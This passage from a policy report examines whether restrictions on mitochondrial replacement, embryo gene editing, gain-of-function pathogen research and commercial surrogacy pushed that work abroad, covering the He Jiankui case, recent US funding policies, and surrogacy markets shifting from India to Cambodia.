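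But these doubts are better arguments against selling the technique than against letting the FDA review it. The agency could still reject a badly designed trial, or insist on male embryos as the Institute of Medicine advised. Australia has legalised the technique for preventing disease and is preparing a national trial, according to UA.News' *New data from the UK raise questions about MRT risks*. Opponents of lifting the clause can fairly reply that any trial would experiment on children who can't consent, and that approval might make it easier to argue for editing embryos' genes. But Americans are already having children through the technique in Albania, where a clinic that charges for each transfer has little reason to run a controlled trial.

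## Gene-edited babies in China and later plans to edit embryos

The spending clause that blocks mitochondrial replacement in the United States also rules out trials with gene-edited embryos. The first gene-edited babies were born in China. The Chinese scientist who created them broke his own country's rules and was not avoiding a ban elsewhere.

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. His team used CRISPR on their embryos to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. One woman gave birth to twin girls in autumn 2018, and another woman later had one edited child. The editing had little medical justification, because clinics can already keep a father's HIV from reaching his child by washing the sperm. At most, it offered some protection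 against catching the virus later in life.

In return, the children faced risks that nobody could measure. CRISPR cuts DNA at a chosen point, and the cell changes the sequence there as it tries to repair the cut. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that the tool sometimes cuts in the wrong place or edits only some of an embryo's cells. Embryologists can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so they can't be sure that the rest are sound. A child can also pass any mistake on to later generations.

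### How he got past the checks

China had prohibited this kind of experiment since 2003. The health ministry's rules barred fertility clinics from manipulating the genes of eggs, sperm or embryos for reproduction. Ethical principles for stem-cell research let scientists modify an embryo, but not grow it for more than 14 days or put it in a womb. Neither document made violations a crime, and the stem-cell principles set no penalties. In 2014, Araki and Ishii had called this kind of ban less enforceable.

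Ethics review should have stopped He Jiankui. He had a form indicating that the ethics committee of HarMoniCare, a private hospital in Shenzhen, had approved the project in March 2017, but the hospital said the signatures looked forged and that its committee had never discussed the work. In January 2019, investigators for Guangdong province concluded that he had fabricated the ethics papers, according to Grens's *Scientist Forged Ethical Reviews for CRISPRed Babies*, which cites the state news agency.

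The team needed a second deception to provide the fertility treatment, because Chinese rules barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction. According to the investigators, the team had other people take blood tests in the volunteers' place. A court later found that the doctors who transferred the embryos hadn't known they were edited. The couples signed consent forms, but in The Hastings Center's *Is Chinese Bioethics Ready to Move Forward from the CRISPR Baby Scandal?*, the sociologist Joy Zhang and the bioethicist Ruipeng Lei describe the form as closer to a business contract, meant to protect the researchers from liability.

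He Jiankui entered the trial in China's public registry on 8 November 2018, after the twins had been born, so registration was useless as a safeguard. Zhang and Lei add that no authority reviewed the record he submitted. But the entry helped expose him. A reporter at MIT Technology Review found it and published the story on 25 November, two days before the opening of an international summit on gene editing in Hong Kong, where He was due to speak.

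Some foreign scientists had known for much longer. Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of a pregnancy in April 2018. Mello objected by email but stayed on as an adviser. Stanford University investigated three of its researchers who had been in contact with He. It cleared them, saying they had taken no part and had told him of their serious concerns.

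The role of Michael Deem, He's doctoral supervisor at Rice University in Texas, is in dispute. The Chinese bioethicist Renzong Qiu wrote in a comment on the Hastings Center essay that Deem had taken part in the trial, helped obtain consent and co-authored the paper on the births. Deem's lawyers said he had done no human research on the project.

A scientist worried about He Jiankui's work had no obvious place to report it. Rumours about a foreign colleague are awkward to report to a foreign ministry, and He's university might have been the wrong place to ask. In 2021, a World Health Organization committee recommended a confidential way to report such work.

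### What the investigators left open

Provincial investigators blamed He personally, accusing him of "evading supervision" in pursuit of fame and fortune. They said he had organised the project privately and raised the money himself. His university said it had not known about the project and pointed out that he had been on unpaid leave since February 2018. It dismissed him on the day the findings appeared.

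Several details are hard to reconcile with the account of He as a lone deceiver. Before the hospital disowned the approval, the administrator who headed its ethics panel told the Associated Press that the panel considered the work ethical. The trial's registry entry listed a Shenzhen government science programme as its funder, although the city's science agency denied paying for the trial. Zhang and Lei describe He as an academic funded by that agency, though that money may not have gone to the embryo work. They also say his research involved at least two hospitals and that he got past four institutions.

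The investigators published only a summary, so outsiders can't tell how much the institutions knew. The provincial government had some reason to blame one person rather than a prominent local university and the city that funded it. But He Jiankui would have had less need for a forged approval if his institutions had quietly backed him. Zhang and Lei blame the system more than any one institution. They argue that China was pushing academics to work with private business without building the oversight to go with it, and that its institutions often had little idea what the others were doing.

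### Whether the work had moved at all

He Jiankui's work was hardly a case of research moving abroad. He had returned from the United States in 2012, three years before Congress passed its spending clause and before anyone had reported using CRISPR in human cells. He then worked in his own country, at or near the university that employed him, and broke rules that had been in force for fifteen years. The closest parallel is the American stem-cell clinics, which stayed in the United States because the law there was seldom enforced.

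Renzong Qiu describes the case as partly one of ethics dumping, a term for research that foreigners do or support in another country because ethical rules at home would stand in the way. If his account of Deem is right, one American took part in China in a trial that the FDA could not have accepted. But nothing public suggests that the project was in China for Deem's benefit, or that it would have stopped without him.

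The case shows that counting permissive countries can be a poor way to predict where the first breach will happen, because China had, on paper, banned the procedure. A scientist with his own laboratory, contacts in local hospitals and the trust of patients may find it easier to break a weak rule at home than to start again in a country with no rule.

### What China changed

The authorities ordered He to stop work within days of the announcement. On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000). Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. The charge was practising medicine illegally, because Chinese law had no offence of making a gene-edited baby. *'Superbabies' startup seeks funds for controversial gene editing push* (Alexander and Swetlitz, 2025) reports that he was also banned for life from working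 in reproductive technology.

In March 2021, an amendment to China's criminal law made it a crime to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal. The maximum sentence is three years in prison for a serious case and seven for an especially serious one. Editing embryos in the laboratory is still legal within limits. The amendment turned a ban in guidelines into a criminal ban, though the three-year maximum is no longer than the sentence He Jiankui had already received under the old law.

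China introduced new national measures on ethical review in 2023. Lei advised on the drafting, and she and Zhang consider them a real improvement. The measures cover research on fertilised eggs and embryos, apply to universities and hospitals that work with private companies, and require institutions to fund their ethics committees properly. They also penalise researchers who use one hospital's ethics approval for work at another, as He did.

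Zhang and Lei still find three gaps in the measures. The measures don't directly address privately funded research. They exempt some studies that use anonymised data or existing samples, but the exemption doesn't cover embryo or reproductive research, so this gap matters less here. Researchers must also record their projects in a national database, but nobody has to review or approve the record, so an entry like He's could still go unread.

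A recent case that did not involve embryos makes the gap over private money look more serious. A six-year-old girl died in March 2025 after an experimental gene-editing treatment for a rare developmental disorder. According to CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing*, her parents paid more than $800,000 to fund the experiment, which the hospital allowed under a provision that does not require approval from national regulators. The lead scientist, Zilong Qiu, left her death out of his paper in *Nature*.

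The hospital's ethics committee had genuinely approved this trial, but that was not a sufficient safeguard either. Shanghai investigators found that Zilong Qiu's team had not properly told the hospital about possible safety problems in monkeys. Qiu lost his post in November 2026, four months after journalists at *Science* and Retraction Watch exposed the death. Until then, the only known penalty was a modest fine on the hospital. As in 2018, reporters found the problem before the authorities acted publicly.

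### The summits and the Russian plan

The organisers of three international summits have set out what scientists regard as acceptable. In Washington in 2015, they said it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing in patients until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed on the use. In Hong Kong in 2018, they condemned He's experiment but called for a responsible pathway towards clinical trials. In London in 2023, they said heritable editing was unacceptable for the time being because its safety and effectiveness had not been established and public debate had not finished.

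None of these statements permanently rules out embryo editing. In May 2025 three professional bodies for cell and gene therapy went further and asked for a ten-year moratorium. They estimated that the research needed to understand the risks would take "much more than a decade", according to Undark.

Denis Rebrikov, a molecular biologist at a large state fertility centre in Moscow, was the first scientist to say openly that he wanted to follow He Jiankui. In June 2019 he told *Nature* that he was considering implanting embryos with an edited CCR5 gene, possibly before the end of the year. Rebrikov thought his medical reason was better than He's, because his patients would be women with HIV who responded poorly to drugs and might infect their children during pregnancy.

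Rebrikov soon turned to an inherited form of deafness. If both parents are deaf because each has two faulty copies of the same gene, every embryo they make will also have two faulty copies. Rebrikov said he had found five such couples. Editing their embryos would avoid the objection that editing is unnecessary when a clinic can select an unaffected embryo, but many people, including many deaf people, don't think deafness is serious enough to justify the risk.

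Russian law was vague about whether its limits on genetic engineering covered embryos, so Rebrikov might have gone ahead and argued about it afterwards. But he said he would not transfer an embryo without official approval, and in October 2019 Russia's health ministry said it was too early to make gene-edited babies. No pregnancy or birth from his work is publicly known. His case is a better example of restraint than the absence of cloned births, because he had the skill and the patients to proceed and had said he wanted to. It may also show how different he was from He Jiankui, who did not wait for official approval.

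### American companies and the search for a host

For several years after that, hardly anyone proposed to make another gene-edited child. Then in 2025 three American start-ups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, were reported to be interested in doing so. All three could do the early work in the United States, because the spending clause covers only clinical trials and, as Alexander and Swetlitz note, there is no outright ban on privately funded editing in the laboratory. A company has no legal reason to go abroad until it wants to start a pregnancy, so the fact that none of them has moved so far is weak evidence about what they would do later.

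Preventive is the best-documented case of a company looking for a permissive country. Glazer, Long and Marcus (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* that it had been searching for places to experiment where embryo editing is allowed. Long later told KQED, in *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies*, that the United Arab Emirates was a possibility. She and her colleagues couldn't find out how this would work, including whether American customers would travel there.

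According to Long, embryo editing is legal in the Emirates, but the 2020 survey of 106 countries lists the Emirates among the five that prohibit heritable editing with possible exceptions. A company might obtain an exception, or might want to do only laboratory research there, and either would be different from moving to a country with no rules.

The Journal also reported that Preventive's executives had privately spoken of a couple with a genetic disease who were interested in taking part. Lucas Harrington, the company's co-founder, said this was inaccurate and that Preventive would not bring a baby to term until research had shown the method to be safe. The company has raised $30 million from investors including Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase (Fortune, 2025).

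The evidence about Honduras is weaker, because nobody has established that Bootstrap Bio meant to make gene-edited babies there. The company's plans, some of which investors had seen, included human trials in Honduras in 2026 or 2027. Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies* took this to mean pregnancies with edited embryos. But Bootstrap had first planned to edit adults' genes, and Alexander and Swetlitz couldn't tell which kind of trial the timetable referred to. In a podcast that Undark cites, Bootstrap's chief executive, Chase Denecke, talked about trials on adults in Próspera, a Honduran economic zone with loose rules on clinical studies.

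Bootstrap stopped work in late 2025, before it got that far, and Denecke told WIRED that the company had run out of money (*Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil*). Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out. One of them, Eriona Hysolli, blamed a Cayman Islands company of the same name that her co-founder, Cathy Tie, governed separately. Companies commonly register in the Caymans, so the registration is not evidence that anyone planned to edit embryos there.

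Tie has since founded Origin Genomics in New York. The company said in March that it would operate only in the United States. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports on a visit to its laboratory, where the work is at an early stage. Its scientists take stem cells from donated embryos that carry inherited diseases and test which editing tools might correct the fault. Tie hopes the results will persuade Congress to drop the clause.

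Other people have been more open about going abroad. At a conference in Berkeley in June 2025, Max Berry, co-founder of the company Nucleostream, suggested that edited embryos could be implanted in foreign countries. Berry said this could probably be done in 12 to 24 months with enough money. The same month, He Jiankui announced plans to move to Austin, Texas, and continue his embryo research there. Tie, who was once personally involved with him, told NPR that he has no part in Origin.

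### What stands in the companies' way

Few couples need embryo editing to have a healthy child, because in most families with an inherited disease some embryos are unaffected and a clinic can test for those. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that parents almost certain to pass the disease to every embryo would account for fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. Harrington has suggested that editing might one day cost $2,000 to $5,000 per cycle. Even if each of a dozen births took five cycles at the higher price, the American market would be worth $300,000 a year.

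A business on that scale could not repay $30 million, so investors must expect higher prices, many more patients or other uses. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, thinks that if editing proves safe, clinics could reasonably offer it to women who produce only a few embryos. Berry went much further, with a slide that said germline modification was "only for enhancement", and told the audience that most of them wanted a smarter baby. Intelligence depends on many genes and on upbringing, so experts doubt that editing could raise it much. But the stem-cell trade suggests that parents might pay for editing anyway, which could create far more demand than Sandberg saw for cloning.

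Gene editing has improved since 2018. Base editing and prime editing change DNA without cutting through both strands, which makes a faulty repair less likely. In one recent study of ordinary body cells, researchers reduced prime editing's unintended insertions and deletions to fewer than one in 500 edits. Embryos are harder to edit because they can end up with a mixture of edited and unedited cells. Researchers who reported on editing human embryos in a 2026 preprint called clinical use premature, according to Callaway.

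The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, where both methods were developed, also has some control over who uses them. Its written licences for CRISPR technologies prohibit using them to modify the human germline. A licensed company would still be bound by its contract if it opened a clinic in Abu Dhabi, but a company without a licence might risk using the methods in a country where the institute has no patent.

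In late 2026, the three children from He's experiment are still the only ones known to have come from edited embryos. Origin and Preventive are still active, and neither is known to have started a pregnancy. Alta Charo, a bioethicist and law professor who advises governments and companies, told NPR that she was very worried about "genome-editing tourism" as the next step. The Emirates are keen to host other kinds of gene editing. In October an Abu Dhabi research company and an American partner announced a trial there (WAM, *IROS, Mammoth Biosciences to conduct UAE’s first trial of gene-editing therapy*, 2026), but it will edit liver cells in adults, who can't pass the change on to their children.

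## Whether restricted pathogen research moved abroad

American federal law has never made it a crime to give a pathogen dangerous new properties. Instead, since 2014, the government has refused for long periods to fund some of this work. These refusals affect other countries too, because the National Institutes of Health (NIH) also funds scientists abroad. According to The Economist's *America has slashed funding for biomedical science abroad*, about 3,600 foreign collaborators received an estimated $400 million from NIH in the year to September 2024, a little over 1% of its grants. Some critics say officials got around their own 2014 funding pause by paying for risky coronavirus research in Wuhan after the pause had stopped it at home. If so, the pause may have made Americans less safe, since an escaped virus can cross borders.

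### The bird-flu dispute

The argument over gain-of-function research involved two countries from the start. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin led the groups that made H5N1 spread between ferrets, and NIH helped pay for both projects. In December 2011, the US government's biosecurity advisers asked *Nature* and *Science* to leave important details out of the two papers. The advisers changed their minds in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and both papers were published by June.

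Thirty-nine flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed in January 2012 to halt such experiments for 60 days, and later extended the halt to a year. They worked in the United States, Europe and Asia, so a scientist who stopped had less reason to fear that a rival abroad would carry on than under a national rule.

The moratorium ended at different times in different countries. In January 2013 the researchers wrote that work should resume only in countries whose governments had settled the conditions for it. They said that the United States had not yet done so and that American-funded laboratories elsewhere should also wait. For a few weeks, a Dutch scientist with European money could restart before a colleague in Wisconsin could. The American rules came out in February, too soon for anyone to have moved a laboratory. The Dutch authorities also had their own restrictions, and made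 Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could publish his paper. He fought the requirement in court for years.

### The funding pause of 2014

In the summer of 2014, US federal laboratories had a series of safety failures. Dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and forgotten vials of smallpox turned up in a storeroom on the NIH campus. The White House announced the funding pause that October.

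The pause applied only to projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals. Scientists could still use federal money to study these viruses as they occur in nature, unless they expected the tests to make a virus more dangerous.

NIH's first list of 18 projects later grew to 21. NIH let ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS, resume during the pause. That left eleven without federal money for the disputed work.

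On 19 December 2017 NIH lifted the pause, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) replaced it with case-by-case review. Before NIH could fund a project expected to create a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic pathogen, a panel had to consider whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. The pause had covered three kinds of virus, but the new rules covered any pathogen that might cause a pandemic.

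Projects from Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories were among the first to pass the review. About eight years after the dispute began, both scientists had permission to resume in the same two cities. This is evidence that they waited for the rules to change rather than moving the work elsewhere. Both ran large, well-known laboratories and had the means to wait, so their example may not apply to a junior researcher whose only grant had stopped.

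### The claim that the pause sent work to Wuhan

The best-known version of the claim spread in the spring of 2020. In this version, Anthony Fauci, who ran NIH's infectious disease institute, outsourced gain-of-function research to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in 2015 because of a moratorium in the US. Proponents point to an NIH grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that studied viruses in wildlife. EcoHealth passed about $600,000 of the money to the Wuhan institute. They also cite a July 2016 email in which EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, told NIH he was happy to hear "that our Gain of Function research funding pause has been lifted". They believe the email shows that EcoHealth knew the research was gain-of-function, and that officials allowed work in China that they had stopped in the US.

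Whether the pause sent research to Wuhan does not depend on the origin of covid-19, which is unresolved. NIH's director favours a laboratory leak, while the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration renews its attack on Anthony Fauci with a discredited claim* (2026) argues for a natural origin.

The main problem with the claim is that the EcoHealth grant began on 1 June 2014, four and a half months before the pause, and EcoHealth had applied for it the year before. The original plan already combined collecting bat viruses in China with laboratory experiments on them. Daszak and Shi Zhengli, the Wuhan institute's leading coronavirus researcher, had been publishing together since 2005. The pause therefore can't have caused the grant or the collaboration. It could still have affected later work under the grant, since some of the disputed experiments took place while the pause was in force.

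But the pause applied to all federal funding and made no exception for foreign laboratories, so moving an NIH-funded experiment to China would not have exempted it. NIH officials understood this. In May 2016, after reading EcoHealth's yearly report, they wrote that some of the planned work appeared to fall under the pause and asked EcoHealth to explain why it should not.

EcoHealth replied that the bat viruses it wanted to use were not known to have infected people and differed considerably from the virus that caused the 2003 SARS epidemic. In July the officials accepted that the experiments could not reasonably be expected to make a virus more dangerous to mammals, which was the test used under the pause. But they required EcoHealth to stop and tell them at once if an altered virus grew much more strongly than the original.

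So officials exempted the work because of what they expected the experiments to do, and location played no part in their stated reasoning. They may have been wrong about the experiments. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to promptly report a result that the grant's terms required it to report, which EcoHealth disputed. Supervision from a distance was also weak. The Economist notes that after the pandemic the Wuhan institute refused to co-operate with its American partner, so investigators could not retrieve records of the research NIH had paid for.

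Much of the public argument has been about the definition of gain-of-function research. Fauci told the Senate in 2021 that NIH had never funded it at the Wuhan institute. In 2024 Lawrence Tabak, NIH's principal deputy director, told a House committee that NIH had, in the generic sense of the term. The two statements are compatible if Fauci meant only the research that came under special rules. The generic sense includes a great deal of ordinary microbiology, and the pause applied to only a small part of it. NIH did pay for gain-of-function research in Wuhan during the pause in that sense, but that doesn't mean the pause prohibited the same research in America.

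If the critics are right that officials should have stopped the work, then NIH failed to apply its own rule to a project already under way, much as the FDA for years failed to apply drug law to most stem-cell clinics. That would be a serious failure of oversight but not relocation, because the research would have continued where EcoHealth had always planned to do it.

The pause probably didn't close the obvious American alternative either. Ralph Baric's laboratory at the University of North Carolina was already working on a related coronavirus study when the pause began, and NIH reviewed the study and let it continue. Shi was a co-author. Her group in Wuhan had discovered the bat virus on which the study was based and shared information about it with the American laboratory, but the disputed experiments took place in North Carolina.

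American money and expertise may still have helped the Wuhan institute do research that many Americans would have considered too risky, under supervision that was too loose. This is a weaker claim than saying the pause moved research abroad, and it would be just as true if there had never been a pause.

### The missing evidence on movement

The Wuhan grant is one case, and other projects might have moved without attracting the same attention. There is no known systematic study of whether they did. To find out, researchers could start with the eleven projects that stayed paused and check whether the same scientists later published similar work from foreign laboratories, whether a foreign funder took over, and whether team members emigrated.

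Showing that research moved abroad would also require a comparison with other research. If Chinese laboratories published more on risky viruses after 2014, this might be because China was spending more on science in general. Researchers would have to show that the restricted topics grew faster than the rest of Chinese virology, and that the growth had some connection to the American projects. Even then, eleven projects are too few to reveal much about indirect effects, such as a student choosing a European laboratory because the American one had lost its grant.

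The best recent figures come from internal NIH data obtained by The Economist. The agency made an average of 2,040 grants a year to projects with foreign components between 2022 and 2024. The average for 2025 and 2026 was 38% lower, or about 1,265. At the agency's institute for ageing, grants with a foreign component fell by 49% and domestic grants by 11%. These figures cover all kinds of biomedical research, not only pathogen research, and they don't show whether any of the foreign scientists found money elsewhere. They do show that NIH is now sending less work abroad, which makes the outsourcing the critics describe less likely than it was.

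There are no data on how much research moved abroad because of the 2014 pause, but there are reasons to expect that little did. Privately funded work remained legal, so a scientist who found private money could stay. A high-containment laboratory is expensive to build and needs permits for each dangerous pathogen, so moving one is much harder than renting an operating theatre. The government also described the pause as temporary, which gave people a reason to wait. However, a scientist could have gone to an existing laboratory abroad, or a foreign colleague could have done the experiment without anyone moving.

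### The 2025 order

Concern about Wuhan shaped the next round of restrictions. In 2024 the US government issued a policy that merged its older rules on risky biology. It barred federal funding for the covered research in seven countries, including China, Russia and Iran (West and Bohn, 2025, *NIH’s Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*). The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to NIH.

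On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. The order suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave the White House science office 120 days to write a new policy. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises Congress, warned that it was unclear whether the older rules still applied in the meantime. The science office missed its early September 2025 deadline by more than ten months.

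NIH treated foreign and American projects differently. The University of Maine told its researchers that under a notice from NIH (2025), which took effect immediately that June, the agency would terminate support for dangerous gain-of-function work by foreign organisations in countries of concern, such as China, or with inadequate oversight. It would suspend support for other dangerous gain-of-function work until the new policy was in place, so American projects might later restart.

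The agency had also restricted overseas funding more generally. In May 2025 it barred universities from using their usual way of passing grant money to overseas partners, and for over a year it largely stopped funding new international partnerships. Jay Bhattacharya, NIH's director, said in an interview that he wanted to put foreign collaborations on a sounder basis "so that a Wuhan situation never happens again".

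### The 2026 policy

The replacement, United States Government (2026), is dated 20 July. It says that some life sciences research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance", and it prohibits federal funding for two kinds of work.

One is dangerous gain-of-function research, which the policy defines by two conditions. The research must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more harmful or easier to spread. It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", for example a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. The definition covers far more than three respiratory viruses and includes threats to crops and livestock. If a project only might produce one of the seven outcomes, an agency can fund it after an independent review body has confirmed that it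 doesn't meet the full definition.

The other prohibited kind is research in countries of concern, or by institutions or individuals of concern outside the United States. The government must publish a list of them. For research in other countries, agencies have to assess the risk and check that the foreign institution has adequate oversight. A university that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and up to five years of future life sciences funding.

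The policy doesn't cover everyone. According to a footnote, stopping all American organisations from doing or funding the research would take new legislation. A university with federal life sciences funding must look for dangerous gain-of-function work paid for by others and report it once a year, but the policy only encourages it to stop that work. An institution with no federal funding is only urged to adopt similar oversight, though refusing may hurt its chances of getting federal money later. The bills listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* would also ban only federally funded work. As in 2014, a scientist who loses a federal grant can look for a private donor before looking for another country, though the government is now more likely to hear about the work.

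### Whether the policy took effect on time

CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* said in July that the policy was due for implementation in mid-November. The policy has several deadlines rather than a single start date. Agencies had 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to create the review body, and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to universities and publish the list of entities of concern. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review committees. However, the policy's opening pages give agencies 180 days to issue their guidance, not 120.

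It isn't clear that agencies met the November deadline. By early December, no implementing guidance from NIH or announcement that the review body existed had come to light, although either could have appeared without much publicity. A 17 November newsletter from the law firm Jones Day (2026) describes the July policy but doesn't mention guidance.

A delay would not have released the funding. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to researchers, said that all flagged projects would stay paused until the agency had set its own requirements. The suspension from the 2025 order also remains in force until both the guidance and the review body are in place. Agency delays would mainly hurt scientists whose projects would pass the review, because nobody can yet approve those projects.

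### The microbiologists' objection

The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy defines the prohibited research too broadly. It warned that shutting down this work would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the policy was a step towards getting other countries to meet American standards. But he wanted the government to invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting research that helps detect, prevent and treat illness. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) quotes other specialists who also feared that the country would be less prepared for outbreaks.

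HHS announced the policy the day before ASM's statement and said it would keep funding research on vaccines, treatments and diagnostics, with strict safeguards for the riskiest work. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from ASPR, the department's emergency preparedness office, says the policy is "not intended to impede" basic or applied research and does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. MyChesCo's *HHS Bars Federal Funding for High-Risk Gain-of-Function Research* reports Bhattacharya as saying that the overwhelming majority of biomedical research brings enormous benefits and that the framework reserves the closest scrutiny for research that could create extraordinary risks.

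These assurances are only as reliable as the definition. A vaccine developer may need to study how a virus could evade a vaccine, and an official could classify that study as either work on a medical countermeasure or a prohibited experiment. The policy says the potential benefit of such work "should be weighed" against the harm but doesn't say how. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) summarises a report in which even some supporters of tighter regulation feared the vague wording would make it harder to tell what the government will fund. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long campaigned against these experiments, sees an advantage in the broad wording. He argues in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that no list could cover everything researchers might come up with, so case-by-case oversight of the grey areas is sensible.

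ASM assumes in its objection that the policy will stop research, at least in America. The government seems less sure that research will stop in other countries, since it has asked them to adopt similar limits. By December 2026 some scientists had been waiting about a year and a half, with no date for a decision on their projects. The 2014 pause lasted about twice as long, but the new restrictions are broader and are meant to be permanent for work that meets the definition. They give scientists a stronger reason to look for money or a laboratory elsewhere.

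## The closing of commercial surrogacy markets in Asia

The movement of commercial surrogacy is much better documented than the fate of the American pathogen projects that lost their funding, which nobody has traced. India, Thailand, Nepal and Cambodia closed their markets to foreigners between 2012 and 2016. Each time, agencies soon reopened in another country, and some took their doctors and surrogates with them.

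A commercial surrogate earns a fee, while an altruistic one receives at most her expenses. The clinic makes the embryo by ordinary IVF, a well-established procedure that Asian clinics had offered for decades. People object to commercial surrogacy mainly because they think it exploits poor women or treats children as goods. It is a disputed service, unlike the risky experiments in some of the earlier cases.

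### Prices and guesses

In the United States, surrogacy costs $120,000 to $150,000, of which the surrogate usually gets $25,000 to $35,000, according to *Moral frameworks of commercial surrogacy within the US, India and Russia*. *The advantages and disadvantages of altruistic and commercial surrogacy in India* puts the Indian price at about a quarter of the American one. News Deeply's *The dark side of Cambodia’s surrogacy boom* reports that a baby from India could cost as little as $15,000.

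India also made the paperwork easy. Hibino (2022), in *Ongoing Commercialization of Gestational Surrogacy due to Globalization of the Reproductive Market*, explains that the clients' names went straight onto the birth certificate. The clients needed no court order and could quickly get the documents to take the child home.

These prices come from particular clinics and deals, but the figures for whole markets are guesses. Estimates of India's trade ranged from $400 million to $1 billion a year, but The Conversation notes that no law required clinics to report how many clients or surrogates they had. *Moral frameworks* describes the $400 million as profit, which would make the trade much larger.

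The global figure is even less reliable. A United Nations report valued the market at $14.95 billion in 2023 and projected $99.75 billion by 2033, according to Scottish Legal News' *UN expert calls for global ban on surrogacy*. At $60,000 a birth, $15 billion would mean 250,000 surrogate births a year, but Georgia, now one of the main destinations, has about 3,000. *Chains of extraction* cites a 2018 estimate of $15 billion for the world's IVF market, which also makes the surrogacy figure look high. The summary of Jones (2026), in *Wombs for hire*, appears to apply the same $15 billion to Thailand, Laos and Cambodia alone, which is not believable.

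### India's slow closure

India allowed commercial surrogacy from 2002, but several scandals turned the government against it. *Narratives of neoliberalism* cites the cases of Manji Yamada and the Balaz twins, surrogate babies who were left stateless. Chatterjee (2017), in *Chasing Global Surrogacy*, adds that women's health groups pressured the government.

In 2012 India barred gay couples from surrogacy. Late in 2015 the government told clinics to stop accepting foreigners. Parliament passed the Surrogacy (Regulation) Act in December 2021, and it ended paid surrogacy for Indians as well when it took effect the next month. Dhillon's *Will India's surrogacy ban drive childless couples and poor women underground?* describes a woman who was still legally carrying a child for 600,000 rupees (about $8,000) in 2022, although some accounts date the general ban to 2017 or 2018.

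After the 2012 rule, clinics in Delhi kept signing up gay clients from around the world. According to the article in The Conversation, by a researcher who had studied Indian surrogacy since 2008, the men shipped frozen sperm to Delhi, where clinics fertilised eggs from Indian donors and placed the embryos in Indian surrogates. The clinics then moved the women to Nepal to give birth, and the clients collected the babies there.

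An earthquake in April 2015 halted this route. Several governments airlifted their citizens' babies out of Nepal, but it is unclear how the Indian surrogate mothers got home.

That September, a Mumbai doctor told the researcher about another route. He brought Kenyan women to India, implanted embryos belonging to gay men, and flew the women back to Nairobi after 24 weeks of pregnancy. He maintained that he had broken no law, because he had only provided IVF to Kenyan patients and had not dealt with gay clients in India.

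Other doctors went abroad. In 2016 The Hindu reported that a doctor from a fertility centre in Hyderabad visited its partner clinic in Ukraine every two months. Indian clients went abroad too. Bhoomi Shah, a single woman from Ahmedabad, could no longer hire a surrogate at home, so she flew to Cambodia and chose from four women there. She expected to pay about 1.5 million rupees ($22,000).

### Thailand and Nepal

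Thailand gained the most from India's restrictions. Its medical council had banned paid surrogacy in 2002, but only in a non-binding guideline. *A Cry for Legal Attention* (2016) says that thousands of couples travelled there and that some people called the country the "womb of Asia".

In the summer of 2014, newspapers around the world reported that an Australian couple had left a baby boy with Down's syndrome, known as Baby Gammy, with his Thai surrogate. Thai authorities also found nine babies in a Bangkok apartment, all fathered by one wealthy Japanese man through surrogates. The military government quickly responded with a 2015 law that limited surrogacy to unpaid arrangements for married heterosexual couples with at least one Thai partner. The surrogate should be a relative, though the law allows exceptions. A government committee must approve each case, and by January 2018 it had approved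 140, according to Hibino.

Nepal had become a destination partly because Indian clinics sent surrogates there. Chatterjee links Nepal's ban to the outcry over the surrogates left behind when Israeli clients and their babies were evacuated after the earthquake. Hibino dates the ban to 2015 and Chatterjee to 2016. The clinics and clients then moved to Cambodia, as did much of the business from Thailand.

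### Cambodia

Cambodia had almost no fertility industry. An IVF laboratory opened in Phnom Penh in September 2014, shortly after the Gammy story broke, and offered surrogacy together with a Thai clinic. Bangkok Post's *A new danger is born as surrogacy moves to Cambodia* calls the timing a coincidence but says agencies in Bangkok quickly used the opportunity.

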